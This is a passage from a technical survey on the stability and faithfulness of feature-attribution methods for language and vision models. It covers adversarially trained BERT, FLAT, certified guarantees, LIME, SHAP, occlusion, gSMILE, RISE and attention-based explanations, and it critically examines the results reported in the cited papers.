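The treated BERT had the least stable attributions in every row, but its predictions were steadier than DistilBERT's. After four replacements, its average confidence on SST-2 was 0.91, against 0.82 for DistilBERT. Much of the difference in attribution stability on SST-2 came from the exact ranking of the words, since the overlap in the top-scoring half was similar, at 75% for BERT and 77% for DistilBERT.

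Adversarial training may have made the attributions less stable. One plausible reason is that it rewards the correct label, whatever words the model uses to reach it. Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, give an example from a recurrent network. After adversarial training, the network labelled both "jacquot's tosca is a treat" and a version ending in "cure" as positive, but its most important word changed from "treat" in the original to "is" in the altered version.

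But Sinha and colleagues report no results for the same BERT without adversarial training. DistilBERT is a smaller model with different weights, so the gap could come from model size, original training or adversarial training.

Chen and Ji, who also co-wrote the earlier study, made the missing comparison. They trained BERT normally, adversarially, and with their own method, FLAT. Adversarial training alternated three to five times between attacking the latest model and retraining it. FLAT gives every word in the vocabulary an importance score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the word's embedding by that score. During training, a penalty pulls the scores of a word and its replacement together, so that the model learns to give "treat" and "cure", for example, equal importance.

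The table gives the results for BERT with TextFooler. The correlations are Kendall's, between integrated gradients on the original and altered test texts. TREC is a dataset of questions to be classified into six types.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial | Accuracy, FLAT | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, adversarial | Correlation, FLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 91.5% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
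| IMDb | 91.7% | 92.5% | 92.8% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| AG News | 93.6% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| TREC | 97.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

Adversarial training lowered the correlation on three of the four datasets and reduced accuracy on AG News by 3.3 points. Chen and Ji also tested DeBERTa, another transformer, and a second attack. Across all 16 combinations of transformer, dataset and attack, adversarial training lowered the correlation in nine, raised it in four and left it unchanged in three, while FLAT raised it in all 16. FLAT's largest reduction in BERT's accuracy was 1.2 points, on TREC.

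These correlations do not strictly measure stability, because the attack tries to change the prediction. Ordinary BERT classified only 4.7% of the SST-2 reviews correctly after the attack, so most pairs compare explanations of very different outputs. BERT trained with FLAT classified 12.4% correctly, which may explain part of FLAT's advantage. TextFooler probably also replaces more words when a model is harder to fool, since it stops once the label changes. This could make adversarial training look worse than it is, but FLAT improved even though it would have had the same disadvantage.

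On SST-2, adversarial training changed BERT's correlation by only 0.02, which suggests that much of the gap between BERT and DistilBERT has another cause. The drop was much larger on AG News, and the training may well explain part of the gap there. Running Sinha and colleagues' search on a BERT without adversarial training would be a better test, because that search keeps the label fixed.

Chen and Ji deliberately did not address how trustworthy the explanation method is, and they did not test whether FLAT's attributions were faithful. FLAT also builds part of the ranking into the model. A word whose embedding always shrinks almost to zero cannot matter much in any sentence, so a stable low score for it may be faithful to the FLAT-trained model without showing that the word also had little effect on the original BERT's predictions.

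### Guaranteeing that the top pixels stay on top

Searching for harmful changes cannot prove that a heatmap is stable, so Levine and colleagues derived a stability guarantee for a variant of SmoothGrad called Sparsified SmoothGrad. For each noisy copy of an image, it scores the pixels with the largest gradients, for example the top 10%, as 1 and the rest as 0. It then averages these scores across the copies, so each pixel's final score is the share of copies in which it was in the top group.

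Let h be such a share, ρ the largest permitted change to the image and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. However the image changes within this limit, Φ⁻¹(h) moves by at most ρ/σ. One pixel may fall by that much while another rises by the same amount, so pixel A is certain to stay ahead of pixel B if

Φ⁻¹(h_A) − Φ⁻¹(h_B) ≥ 2ρ/σ

Suppose A is in the top group in 80% of the noisy copies and B in 60%. The left side is 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59. With σ = 0.1, A stays ahead of B for any input change of up to about 0.03.

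The same comparison guarantees a minimum top-k overlap. If fewer than 70 of the top 100 pixels stayed in the top 100, at least one pixel from below rank 130 would have to overtake one from the top 70. If the comparison rules this out, the overlap is at least 70%.

Levine and colleagues calculated guarantees for ResNet-50 on 64 ImageNet photographs, with ρ = 0.03 and pixel values from 0 to 1. The distance ρ is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so a limit of 0.03 covers a tiny region. In an ordinary digital photograph, where each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, at most 58 of the 150,528 values can change by one step. Ghorbani and colleagues changed every value by up to eight steps, which can add up to a distance about 400 times as large.

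The guarantee holds with a set probability, such as 95%, because the shares are estimated from a limited number of copies. With SmoothGrad's usual 50 copies, the allowance for estimation error would be 0.395 on a scale from 0 to 1, too large for a useful guarantee. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduced it to 0.031. Even then, a version of ordinary SmoothGrad adapted to the theorem had practically no guaranteed overlap. The sparsified version did better because it ignores how large the gradients are.

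In a CIFAR-10 test that searched for small input changes that would alter the heatmaps, a relaxed form of the new method was clearly more stable than SmoothGrad, but no more stable than an existing variant that averages squared gradients. Levine and colleagues compared heatmap quality by eye and did not test faithfulness. The theorem applies to any method with scores between 0 and 1, including one that ignores the model.

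### Guaranteeing the prediction when features are added

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) offers a different guarantee, for explanations that select some of the input's features, such as the top quarter of an image's patches. In one example, a vision transformer given only the selected patches classified the picture as a goldfish with 96% confidence. When one more patch was added, it classified the picture as an axolotl with 55% confidence.

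To rule out such changes, Xue and colleagues replace the classifier with an average over many masked copies of the input. Each copy keeps any given feature with probability λ. An added patch is therefore visible in only a share λ of the copies, so it can change the average probability of any label by at most λ. The leading label may lose λ while the runner-up gains λ, which reduces the gap between them by at most 2λ per patch. The prediction is then safe for up to

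r = (p_A − p_B) / 2λ

added patches, where p_A and p_B are the two highest probabilities when only the selected features are visible. The same formula, with the probabilities for the full input, gives the number of unselected patches that one can remove from it.

With λ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, r is 1.2, so the guarantee covers one patch. The gap between the probabilities cannot exceed 1, so r cannot exceed 2 at this λ, and two patches are about 3% of the 64 into which Xue and colleagues divided each image. A smaller λ extends the guarantee but hides more of each image, and accuracy fell as λ decreased, more sharply for ResNet-50 than for ViT or RoBERTa. Their searches for harmful additions suggested that the prediction often stayed the same when as much as half of the input changed, so the guarantee is very conservative.

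The guarantee covers only the label that the averaged classifier gives one fixed input when more or fewer of its features are visible. It does not limit how the attribution scores change when someone adds noise to the pixels or replaces a word. Xue and colleagues do include one check related to faithfulness, testing whether the selected features alone lead to the same label as the full input.

In 2025, *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* proposed a weaker guarantee that needs no smoothing. The method adds random sets of up to r features to the explanation and counts how often the prediction stays the same. About 150 random sets are enough to estimate this rate to within 0.1 with 90% confidence, for any model. The method gave useful results for ViT and RoBERTa at values of r where Multiplicative Smoothing gives no guarantee. But even when the rate is high, rare additions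 can still change the label, and someone who wants to mislead could search for them.

The same paper found that mild smoothing, which keeps each feature with a probability of at least one half, often raised this rate with little loss of accuracy. RoBERTa gained more than ViT. The experiment used random selections of features as explanations, so the gain came from making the model less sensitive to missing features, which would not make a poor attribution more faithful.

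## Are explanations that need no internal access more stable?

Occlusion, LIME, SHAP and gSMILE use no gradients. They change the input, run the model again and compare the outputs. They can be used on many commercial systems because they don't need the model's weights, but they aren't necessarily stable. In the most direct comparison, on BERT, occlusion was less stable than the plain gradient, and LIME was much less stable. However, LIME was best at finding the words whose removal changed the output. Part of LIME's instability comes from its random sampling, and more runs of the model would reduce that part.

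### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Occlusion, also called leave-one-out, removes or replaces one token at a time and records how far the model's score falls. If a classifier gives "a sometimes tedious film" a probability of 0.98 for "negative" and gives "a sometimes film" 0.55, the occlusion score of "tedious" is 0.43. Scoring every token in a text of n tokens takes n + 1 runs of the model, and repeating the calculation gives the same scores.

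LIME removes several words at once. It makes many copies of the text, each without a random selection of its words, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a surrogate model to the results:

g(z) = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + … + θ_d z_d

Here d is the number of words, and z_i is 1 if the copy contains word i and 0 if it does not. The fit finds the coefficients θ that minimise

Σ_j w_j (f(x_j) − g(z_j))²

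where x_j is the j-th copy, z_j lists which words it contains, f is the real model, and the weight w_j is larger for copies closer to the original. The coefficient θ_i is the score of word i.

SHAP estimates Shapley values, which have an exact formula:

φ_i = (1/d) Σ_S [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

S runs over all groups of words that leave out word i, f(S) is the output when only the words in S are visible, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such groups of size |S|. The formula averages the effect of adding word i over all groups of the same size, then averages the results across sizes.

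The three methods do not all agree on a review that contains both "tedious" and "dull", for a model that outputs 1 if either word is present and 0 otherwise. Occlusion gives each word zero, because removing one word while the other remains doesn't change the output. Adding "tedious" to an empty review raises the output by 1, and adding it to a review with "dull" raises it by 0, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. LIME also gives each word 0.5 if it weights the four possible versions of the review (both words, either one, or neither) equally. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, point out that occlusion and Shapley values are special cases of LIME's fit. The methods differ largely in which altered texts they count and how much weight they give each one.

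### gSMILE, step by step

LIME needs a number to predict, such as the probability of a label, but a generative language model returns text. Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, therefore use the distance between two answers as the number. Their stated motive is that most people can reach the leading models only through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns an answer. The procedure has five steps:

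1. Make altered versions of the prompt by removing or replacing words.
2. Send the original and every altered prompt to the model and collect the answers.
3. Measure how far each altered prompt is from the original, and give closer prompts more weight.
4. Measure how far each new answer is from the original answer.
5. Fit a weighted linear surrogate that predicts the change in the answer from the words that changed in the prompt. Its coefficients become the heatmap.

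For the third step, gSMILE uses word mover's distance. This treats a text as a pile of earth spread evenly over the positions of its words in an embedding space, and finds the least work that turns one pile into the other. Suppose "a tedious film" becomes "a dull film", and the embeddings of "tedious" and "dull" are 0.6 apart. Each word holds a third of the earth, and "a" and "film" stay where they are, so the distance is 0.6/3 = 0.2. The weight of an altered prompt at distance δ is

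w = exp(−(δ/σ)²)

where σ sets how quickly the weight falls. With σ = 0.4, the prompt at distance 0.2 gets a weight of 0.78, while one at distance 0.8 gets only 0.02.

The fourth step applies the same least-work calculation, whose general name is the Wasserstein distance, to the answers. In theory it compares the probabilities of all possible answers, but in practice gSMILE compares embeddings of the answers that the model generated. If the model picks its words partly at random, the same prompt can produce two different answers with a nonzero distance between them.

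To filter out such noise, Dehghani and colleagues pool the embeddings of the two answers, split the pool at random 100,000 times, and count how often a random split gives a larger distance than the real one. They discard altered prompts whose distance could easily have arisen by chance. But an altered prompt that leaves the answer unchanged is good evidence that the missing word did not matter. If the filter discards every prompt that lacks a certain word, there is no evidence about that word to fit the surrogate to.

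Because a gSMILE score is a distance, a high score also shows only that the answer changed a lot without the word, not whether the word favoured the answer or counted against it.

### One more sample, a different explanation

The coefficients of a surrogate depend on which altered inputs it is fitted to. Suppose a prompt contains the words A, B and C. Removing A shifts the output by 0.6, removing B by 0.1, and removing C by 0.3. A linear surrogate fitted to these three samples and the unaltered prompt matches all four exactly, so the effects it assigns to A, B and C are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.

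If we add a fifth sample that omits both A and C and has a shift of 0.6, no linear surrogate can match all five samples, because the separate effects of A and C add up to 0.9. The table shows the least-squares effects.

| Samples in the fit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered prompt and single removals | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| The same, plus A and C removed together | 0.45 | 0.025 | 0.15 |
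| The same, with a quarter of the weight on the added sample | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The 0.45 for A is a sensible average, because removing A shifts the output by 0.6 when C is present but adds only 0.3 (from 0.3 to 0.6) when C is already missing. The fall for B is harder to defend, because the added sample contains no information about B. B's score falls because the best-fitting surrogate has an intercept θ₀ of 0.075, so it predicts a shift of 0.075 even for the unaltered prompt. B's coefficient then covers only the remaining 0.025 of the 0.1 shift caused by removing B.

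The model and the prompt are the same in every row of the table. LIME and gSMILE choose their altered inputs at random, so two runs on the same text can differ as these rows do. The three words keep the same order here because their effects are far apart. In a review with dozens of words of nearly equal importance, the order would change too.

### The plain gradient, occlusion and LIME on BERT

Yin and colleagues, who proposed VaPGD, also tested the older methods on BERT classifiers for three datasets, with 200 texts from each. To measure stability, they replaced up to four tokens with synonyms, allowing the output probability to change by at most 0.1, and searched for the replacements that most lowered the Spearman correlation between the explanations before and after the change. The search treats every explanation method as a black box, so it can attack LIME as well as gradient-based methods.

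The removal test for faithfulness replaced the top 10% to 50% of tokens with a padding token and measured how much the model's output fell. A larger drop indicates a more faithful explanation.

| Method | Stability: SST-2 | Yelp | AG News | Drop after removal: SST-2 | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.39 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Plain gradient | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
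| Gradient times input | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Occlusion | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

On all three datasets, the plain gradient was the most stable of these methods and LIME had the largest drop after removal. So a method can be good at finding the words a model needs and still give a very different ranking after a few words are replaced with synonyms.

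Internal access does not separate the stable methods from the unstable ones. Occlusion, which needs no internal access, was more stable than gradient times input on every dataset. But the plain gradient was also stable, even though it uses the same gradient as gradient times input. It may be stable partly because its scores contain little information about the task, since Zafar and colleagues found that its top tokens barely depended on what the classification head had learned.

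The removal test may favour LIME and occlusion because they also work by removing tokens. Yin and colleagues also ran a test that suits gradients. It changes only the embeddings of the top-scoring tokens and finds the smallest change that flips the label, so smaller is better. On SST-2 the smallest change was 0.55 for the plain gradient, 0.63 for LIME and 0.66 for occlusion. The plain gradient also beat both on the other two datasets.

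LIME's lead on the removal test did not hold for every network. With a BiLSTM on Yelp, removing LIME's top tokens lowered the output by only 0.38, compared with 0.75 for occlusion and 0.78 for integrated gradients. With BERT, in a variant of the test that keeps only the top tokens, LIME matched occlusion on SST-2 and did slightly worse than occlusion on Yelp.

### How much of LIME's instability is sampling noise?

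LIME would not get a perfect stability score even on unchanged text, because a second run draws different copies. Yin and colleagues fitted it with between 100 and 800 copies per text. Yelp reviews average about 120 tokens, so with 100 copies, LIME has more coefficients to estimate than data points for a typical review. Its stability was 0.46 on SST-2 (19 tokens on average), 0.12 on AG News (36 tokens), and 0.00 on Yelp. Sampling noise would produce this pattern, since longer texts need more copies.

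The search exaggerates the instability of noisy explanations because it tries many synonyms and keeps the one with the lowest correlation. Random scores have no connection to the text, so their correlation would average zero without the search, but the table shows −0.25 to −0.39. The search can lower LIME's correlation in the same way, since LIME's scores are also noisy. LIME's 0.00 on Yelp is therefore better than random scores would get.

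Changes in the order of unimportant words may also have lowered LIME's rank correlations. Suppose an explanation of a 120-word review always puts the same ten words at the top and lists the other 110 in random order. The rank correlation between two such explanations would average only about 0.23, yet removing the top 10% of words would work equally well with either. This could explain why LIME had a stability of zero but the best removal score on Yelp.

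Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured the noise in LIME's explanations. They kept the texts and classifiers (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) fixed, varied the number of perturbed copies from 1,000 to 7,000, and compared each explanation with one from LIME's default of 5,000. Average similarity was 82% and 84% on two of the datasets and 71.5% on IMDb film reviews. On IMDb, explanations from fewer than 4,000 copies differed considerably after even slight changes in the number of copies.

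LIME's sampling noise falls with the square root of the number of copies, so 5,000 copies leave about a third of the noise of 500. Burger and colleagues therefore argue that experiments with 500 copies greatly overstate how much LIME reacts to changes in the text.

They attribute only some of the instability to noise. Their search keeps LIME's top-ranked words and replaces less important ones. In a patient's description of symptoms, it changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The model still predicted peptic ulcers, but "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third to eleventh in LIME's ranking.

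Occlusion is further evidence that noise is only part of the problem. It uses no random sampling, yet it was less stable than the plain gradient on all three of Yin and colleagues' datasets. One likely reason is that the stability test limits how much the output may change for the complete text, but not for the text with a word missing. BERT can give nearly the same output for a review and its reworded version, but that output can still change by different amounts when the same word is removed from each.

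A useful control would be to run LIME twice on the unchanged text and report the correlation between those two runs next to the correlation after rewording. Only the difference between the two correlations is due to the rewording.

### Two earlier comparisons

Sinha and colleagues ran their synonym experiments on LIME as well as on integrated gradients, with 500 copies per text. Their SST-2 results for LIME are unusable because the preprint's tables of rank correlations and top-half overlaps contain the same 45 numbers, so at least one table must be wrong. The abstract of the published version doesn't resolve this, because it gives a drop of over 20% in both measures when less than 10% of the words changed, without separating LIME from integrated gradients.

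The AG News tables do not have this problem. The next table gives the average Spearman correlations after replacing up to 10% of the words with synonyms, chosen either by a search or at random.

| Model | Integrated gradients, selected | LIME, selected | Integrated gradients, random | LIME, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
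| Adversarially trained BERT | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

LIME was less stable than integrated gradients for DistilBERT and RoBERTa but more stable for the adversarially trained BERT. Using a search to select the synonyms made little difference for LIME, with a gap of at most 0.06. This is consistent with much of the lost correlation coming from drawing new copies rather than from the synonyms.

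In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared LIME, SHAP and occlusion with four methods that need internal access, using a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits. They estimated each method's local Lipschitz constant by searching around each of 100 test images. They concluded that model-agnostic methods, especially LIME, were more prone to instability than gradient methods.

The search tried only 40 altered images for LIME and SHAP, compared with 200 for the other methods, because LIME and SHAP are slow. A longer search would probably have found even larger changes for these two methods.

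Sampling noise can make LIME look less stable than it is. The measure divides the change in the explanation by the distance between the two images. If two runs of LIME on the same image differ by 0.05, and the search picks an altered image 0.01 away, the ratio is about 5 even if LIME did not react to the alteration at all. Occlusion has no sampling noise, but adding faint random noise to an image of one digit still changed its occlusion heatmap dramatically while barely affecting the predicted probability.

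Stability also depends on the model being explained. In an example with two input features, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier but not for a small neural network. None of these experiments used a transformer, so they support the BERT results only indirectly.

### What a smooth model guarantees

Removal-based explanations, such as occlusion scores and Shapley values, have a mathematical advantage over the gradient. Lin and colleagues proved that a limit on the model's Lipschitz constant also limits how much these scores can change when the input changes. The same limit does not make the gradient stable.

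Let L be the model's Lipschitz constant, and suppose removal means replacing a feature with a fixed baseline value. First, take two inputs x and x′ and remove the same features from both. The removed features are now identical, so the outputs still differ by at most L‖x − x′‖. Second, an occlusion score is the difference between two such outputs, and a Shapley value is an average of such differences, so each score changes by at most 2L‖x − x′‖. Third, combining d features gives

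‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖

The smooth maximum S from the example of "tedious" and "dull", which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, shows what the bound does and does not guarantee. The table gives the scores at the two inputs where the plain gradient reverses, with zero as the baseline.

| Method | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) |
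| Occlusion | (0.013, 0.003) | (0.003, 0.013) |
| Shapley values | (0.503, 0.493) | (0.493, 0.503) |

The two inputs are 0.014 apart, so the bound is 0.04. The occlusion scores and the Shapley values each change by 0.014, well within the bound, while the gradient changes by 0.65. The Shapley heatmaps for the two inputs would look the same.

The occlusion heatmaps might still change a lot, because most software rescales scores before colouring them. Rescaling these scores to sum to 1 gives (0.81, 0.19) and (0.19, 0.81), a bigger reversal than the gradient's. The bound limits the absolute change in the scores, so it guarantees little stability in the heatmaps when all the scores are tiny. It also doesn't prevent changes in the scores' order, which reverses for all three methods, so it is consistent with the low rank correlations on BERT.

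Shapley values are somewhat more stable than occlusion scores because they average over many groups of words. Suppose rewording a 20-word text changes the model's output by 0.1, but only when word i alone is missing. The occlusion score of word i then changes by 0.1, while its Shapley value changes by only 0.005, because the comparison between the full text and the text without word i makes up a twentieth of the average.

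Lin and colleagues' theorem assumes that the model has a global Lipschitz constant, which standard attention lacks unless something such as LayerNorm bounds its inputs. For text, the distance between the embeddings of two synonyms is not small, so the theorem's bound can be too loose to be useful. The theorem gives no factor for LIME, whose result depends on its weights and other settings. It covers Shapley values computed from every group of words, but not SHAP's estimates from a sample.

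Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative, but their experiments on wine measurements and handwritten digits supported the practical lesson. Stronger weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small and so tends to lower its Lipschitz constant, made the Shapley values more stable. So the stability of an explanation depends on how the model behaves, even when the explanation needs no internal access.

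### Has anyone shown that gSMILE is stable?

Dehghani and colleagues tested stability by adding one token to the end of each of ten prompts. They compared the sets of important words before and after using the Jaccard index, which is the number of words the sets share divided by the number of distinct words across them. The average was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.44 for Claude 2.1, all now older models. Two sets of three words that share two words have an index of 0.5, so one extra token typically replaced a substantial part of the list for Llama and Claude.

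Some of the changes behind these figures may be correct, because the test does not require the model's answer to stay the same. Random variation also contributes to the figures. When Dehghani and colleagues repeated the analysis of "What is the meaning of life?" ten times, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.005 for GPT-3.5, 0.033 for Claude and 0.066 for Llama. GPT-3.5 had the least variation between repeats and the highest stability, but one prompt is not enough to establish a link.

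The gSMILE paper's conclusion describes the method's stability and fidelity as comparable to those of tools with privileged access to a model, but none of the paper's experiments tests this for stability. The paper shows a gSMILE heatmap next to one of Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace computations inside a model, but it does not alter the prompt and measure how much each explanation changes. It also describes gSMILE as more stable than LIME and Bay-LIME, a LIME variant with a Bayesian surrogate. However, its stability table covers only gSMILE, and it compares the three methods only on running time and how well the surrogate fits.

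The linear surrogate often fit poorly. With 32 altered prompts, it accounted for about 71% of the weighted variation in GPT-3.5's answers. With 256, it accounted for 43% for GPT-3.5 and only about a quarter for Llama and Claude. The heatmap therefore leaves out most of the effect that the altered prompts had on Llama's and Claude's answers.

The evidence on faithfulness is weaker still. Dehghani and colleagues marked the words they considered important, measured how well gSMILE's heatmaps matched them, and correlated this agreement with benchmark accuracy across the three models. The correlation was 0.994, but it rests on only three points. Agreement with words that people chose also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, so a removal test would be more relevant.

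### Many runs on broken sentences

A plain gradient takes only two passes through the network. Occlusion takes 121 runs for a 120-token review, and LIME takes 5,000 by default. Exact Shapley values for 20 words take about a million runs (2²⁰).

gSMILE has to wait for a generated answer each time. With 60 altered prompts, one explanation took 171 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 373 seconds for Claude. LIME took 157 and 355 seconds, so most of the time goes on querying the model and not on the Wasserstein distance. Dehghani and colleagues mention using 1,024 altered prompts for one input. At the same speed, that would take about 49 minutes on GPT-3.5. Someone who reduces the number to save money also gets a noisier explanation.

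The altered inputs are often unlike anything in the training data. "A sometimes film" is not English, and many of LIME's copies lack half their words or more. A score may then partly reflect how the model handles fragments rather than what the missing word contributed to the complete sentence. Hase, Xie and Bansal, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that researchers commonly remove features both to create explanations and to evaluate them. A method can therefore score well on a removal test by describing the same odd reactions that occur during the test. With generative models, a garbled prompt can also lead to an invented or irrelevant answer, which Dehghani and colleagues list among gSMILE's limitations.

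One remedy is to have a language model fill each gap with likely words and to average the classifier's outputs. This keeps the sentences natural, but it makes a word's score depend on how easy the word is to guess from context. The language model mostly puts an easily guessed word back, so that word gets a score near zero even if the classifier relies on it.

Filling gaps can also reduce stability. When the replacements depend on the surrounding words, the constant L in the bound of Lin and colleagues grows to L + 2BM, where B is the largest output the model can give and M is how quickly the likely replacements change with the visible words. M is zero if the features are independent, but words in a sentence depend heavily on one another. Changing "film" to "flick" may change the words the language model proposes for the gap before it, which changes the missing word's score even if the classifier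 treats "film" and "flick" alike.

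## Do these findings hold for large generative language models?

Most stability experiments so far have tested explanations of a single label for a short text, using models with at most a few hundred million parameters. A chatbot writes hundreds of tokens in reply to a prompt that may be thousands of tokens long, and its model can be a hundred times larger. Gradients and attention weights are defined the same way in such a model, but there is very little evidence on how stable they are.

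### Explaining an answer of many tokens

A generative model computes a probability for each next token, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. The probability of a whole response r to a prompt p is the product of these probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log P(r | p) = Σ_k log P(r_k | p, r_1 … r_(k−1))

Each term in the sum has its own attribution, so a 200-token reply to a 1,000-token prompt has 200,000 scores for the prompt alone. Adding these up across the reply gives one score per prompt token, but opposite effects cancel. If a prompt token has a gradient times input of 0.8 for one reply token and −0.8 for another, its total is zero even though it mattered to both.

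Explaining a single token may not explain the whole answer. If a model writes "Paris" as two tokens, "Par" and "is", an attribution for "is" mostly points to "Par" and gives the question little weight, because "is" almost certainly follows "Par". When Lan and colleagues tested their attention method on Llama 3.1-8B, they scored every step of the answer and kept the one where the map ranked the correct words best, which a user can't do without already knowing the correct words.

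Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score the whole response at once:

A_i = log [P(r | p) / P(r | p with token i unknown)]

If a response has a probability of 0.02 with the full prompt and 0.005 when token i is unknown, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. The second probability is an average over every possible token in that position, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Calculating it exactly would require running the model once for every token in the vocabulary. The method doesn't need gradients, but it needs the model's probabilities, which are easy to get only when the model runs locally. Outside users of a closed model usually can't access its gradients or attention weights. If they can see only the text of the answer, they have to compare texts, as gSMILE does.

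Longer answers also make stability harder to test. With a classifier, the tester can discard every rewording that changes the label. A chatbot may answer a reworded question with the same facts in different words, which makes it unclear whether the output stayed the same. The tester can instead generate explanations for the original answer under both prompts, but the model might never have given that answer to the reworded prompt.

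### When the prompt repeats itself

Long prompts often repeat information, for example when a search component supplies overlapping passages. If two passages both state the fact the model needs, deleting only one doesn't change the output, so occlusion misses both, as it did with "tedious" and "dull".

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, by Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, tests explanations on such prompts, using open models and questions from SQuAD. The paper lists GPT-2, OPT and Mistral as example models, but names only GPT-2 and OPT-125M alongside results, and both are small and old. The prompts consist of units such as an instruction, a passage or the question, and each unit gets one score. Sengupta and colleagues duplicated, paraphrased or reordered units and compared the scores only when the model's output stayed the same, a stricter condition than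 most earlier studies used.

They compared attention, leaving out one unit at a time, and their own method, RISE ("Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation"). They did not test a gradient method, although the paper lists gradient maps as unstable. RISE scores a unit C_i by

RISE(C_i) = I(C_i; T | all other units) / Σ_j I(C_j; T | all other units)

where T is the model's output. The quantity I, conditional mutual information, measures how much C_i reduces the uncertainty about T for someone who already knows the rest of the prompt. The main results for altered SQuAD prompts are:

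| Method | Rank correlation | Top-5 overlap | Splitting of credit among duplicates (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Leaving out one unit | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

RISE was the least stable of the three on both measures, although the abstract presents it as significantly more stable than perturbation-based methods. Sengupta and colleagues reply that a low rank correlation is expected, because RISE is designed to take credit away from repeated units. But attention also did better than RISE on the splitting measure.

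The top-5 overlaps are hard to interpret because the prompts have few units. One example in the paper has five (an instruction, three passages and the question), so any two rankings of it have the same top five. With seven units, two unrelated rankings would share 71% of their top five on average.

A second table gives much better results for RISE, with rank correlations of 0.74 for duplicated prompts, 0.69 for paraphrased ones and 0.72 for reordered ones, and top-5 overlaps of 0.86 to 0.91. The paper describes these figures as a breakdown of the main results, but the main rank correlation is 0.31, which cannot be the average of these three. In another experiment, on 30 prompts with overlapping passages, RISE and leaving out one unit have identical results on both measures, including the standard deviations, so RISE may have simply left out one unit at a time in that experiment.

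The definition of redundancy causes a deeper problem. Suppose an instruction, a decisive passage and a less important passage have RISE scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and a second copy of the decisive passage is then added to the prompt. Each copy adds nothing when the other is present, so both score zero, and rescaling gives the instruction 0.25 and the less important passage 0.75. The answer hasn't changed, but the passage it came from has dropped from the highest score to the lowest.

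The paper proves that exact duplicates both receive a score of zero. It also states that adding a redundant unit leaves the scores of all the original units unchanged. These statements contradict each other because an exact copy counts as redundant under the paper's definition. The example shows that the second statement is wrong.

Shapley values would divide the credit between the two copies. Sengupta and colleagues object that this can look as if several independent sources supported the answer. But a score of zero is worse for tracing where the answer came from, and is right only for checking whether one copy could be deleted.

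In the paper's example prompt, leaving out the question had the largest effect, at 92% of the total score, while a simplified version of RISE gave the question a score of about zero. Sengupta and colleagues consider the near-zero score an improvement, because removing the question disrupts any answer. But the same passages can support many different questions, so you can't tell from the other units which one the user asked, and by RISE's definition the question should therefore get a high score.

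### Attention and gradients in larger models

Attention Consistency, a method from Lan and colleagues, gives high scores to prompt tokens that receive strong attention in every layer. For each token, it takes the largest weight m that any head gives the token in each layer, computes 0.8m + 0.2, and multiplies the results across layers. The added 0.2 keeps the score from falling to nearly zero when a token receives almost no attention in one layer.

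Multiplying factors across layers can magnify small changes in the weights. If a token's largest weight is 0.5 in each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1-8B, every layer contributes a factor of 0.6. If the weight falls to 0.45 in every layer, the factor drops to 0.56 and the final score is about nine times smaller. The same fall in only one layer would lower the score by just 7%. The tests on 350 SQuAD questions measured plausibility and faithfulness but not stability, so it remains an open question how often rewording a prompt shifts many layers in the same direction. One faithfulness test removes tokens and measures how much worse the model predicts the text. The method scored about the same as AttnLRP on this test (−0.118 against −0.126 for AttnLRP, where lower is better).

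Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, turn the whole transformer into one linear map for a given input. They hold the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisors constant, much as Ali and colleagues did. They also replace each unit's activation function in the feed-forward networks with multiplication by a constant, so a unit that turns 2 into 1.9 becomes multiplication by 0.95. The map has a number for every pairing of an input value with an output value. For 128 tokens with 768 values each, that is 9.7 billion numbers, which the method condenses into one score per pair of tokens.

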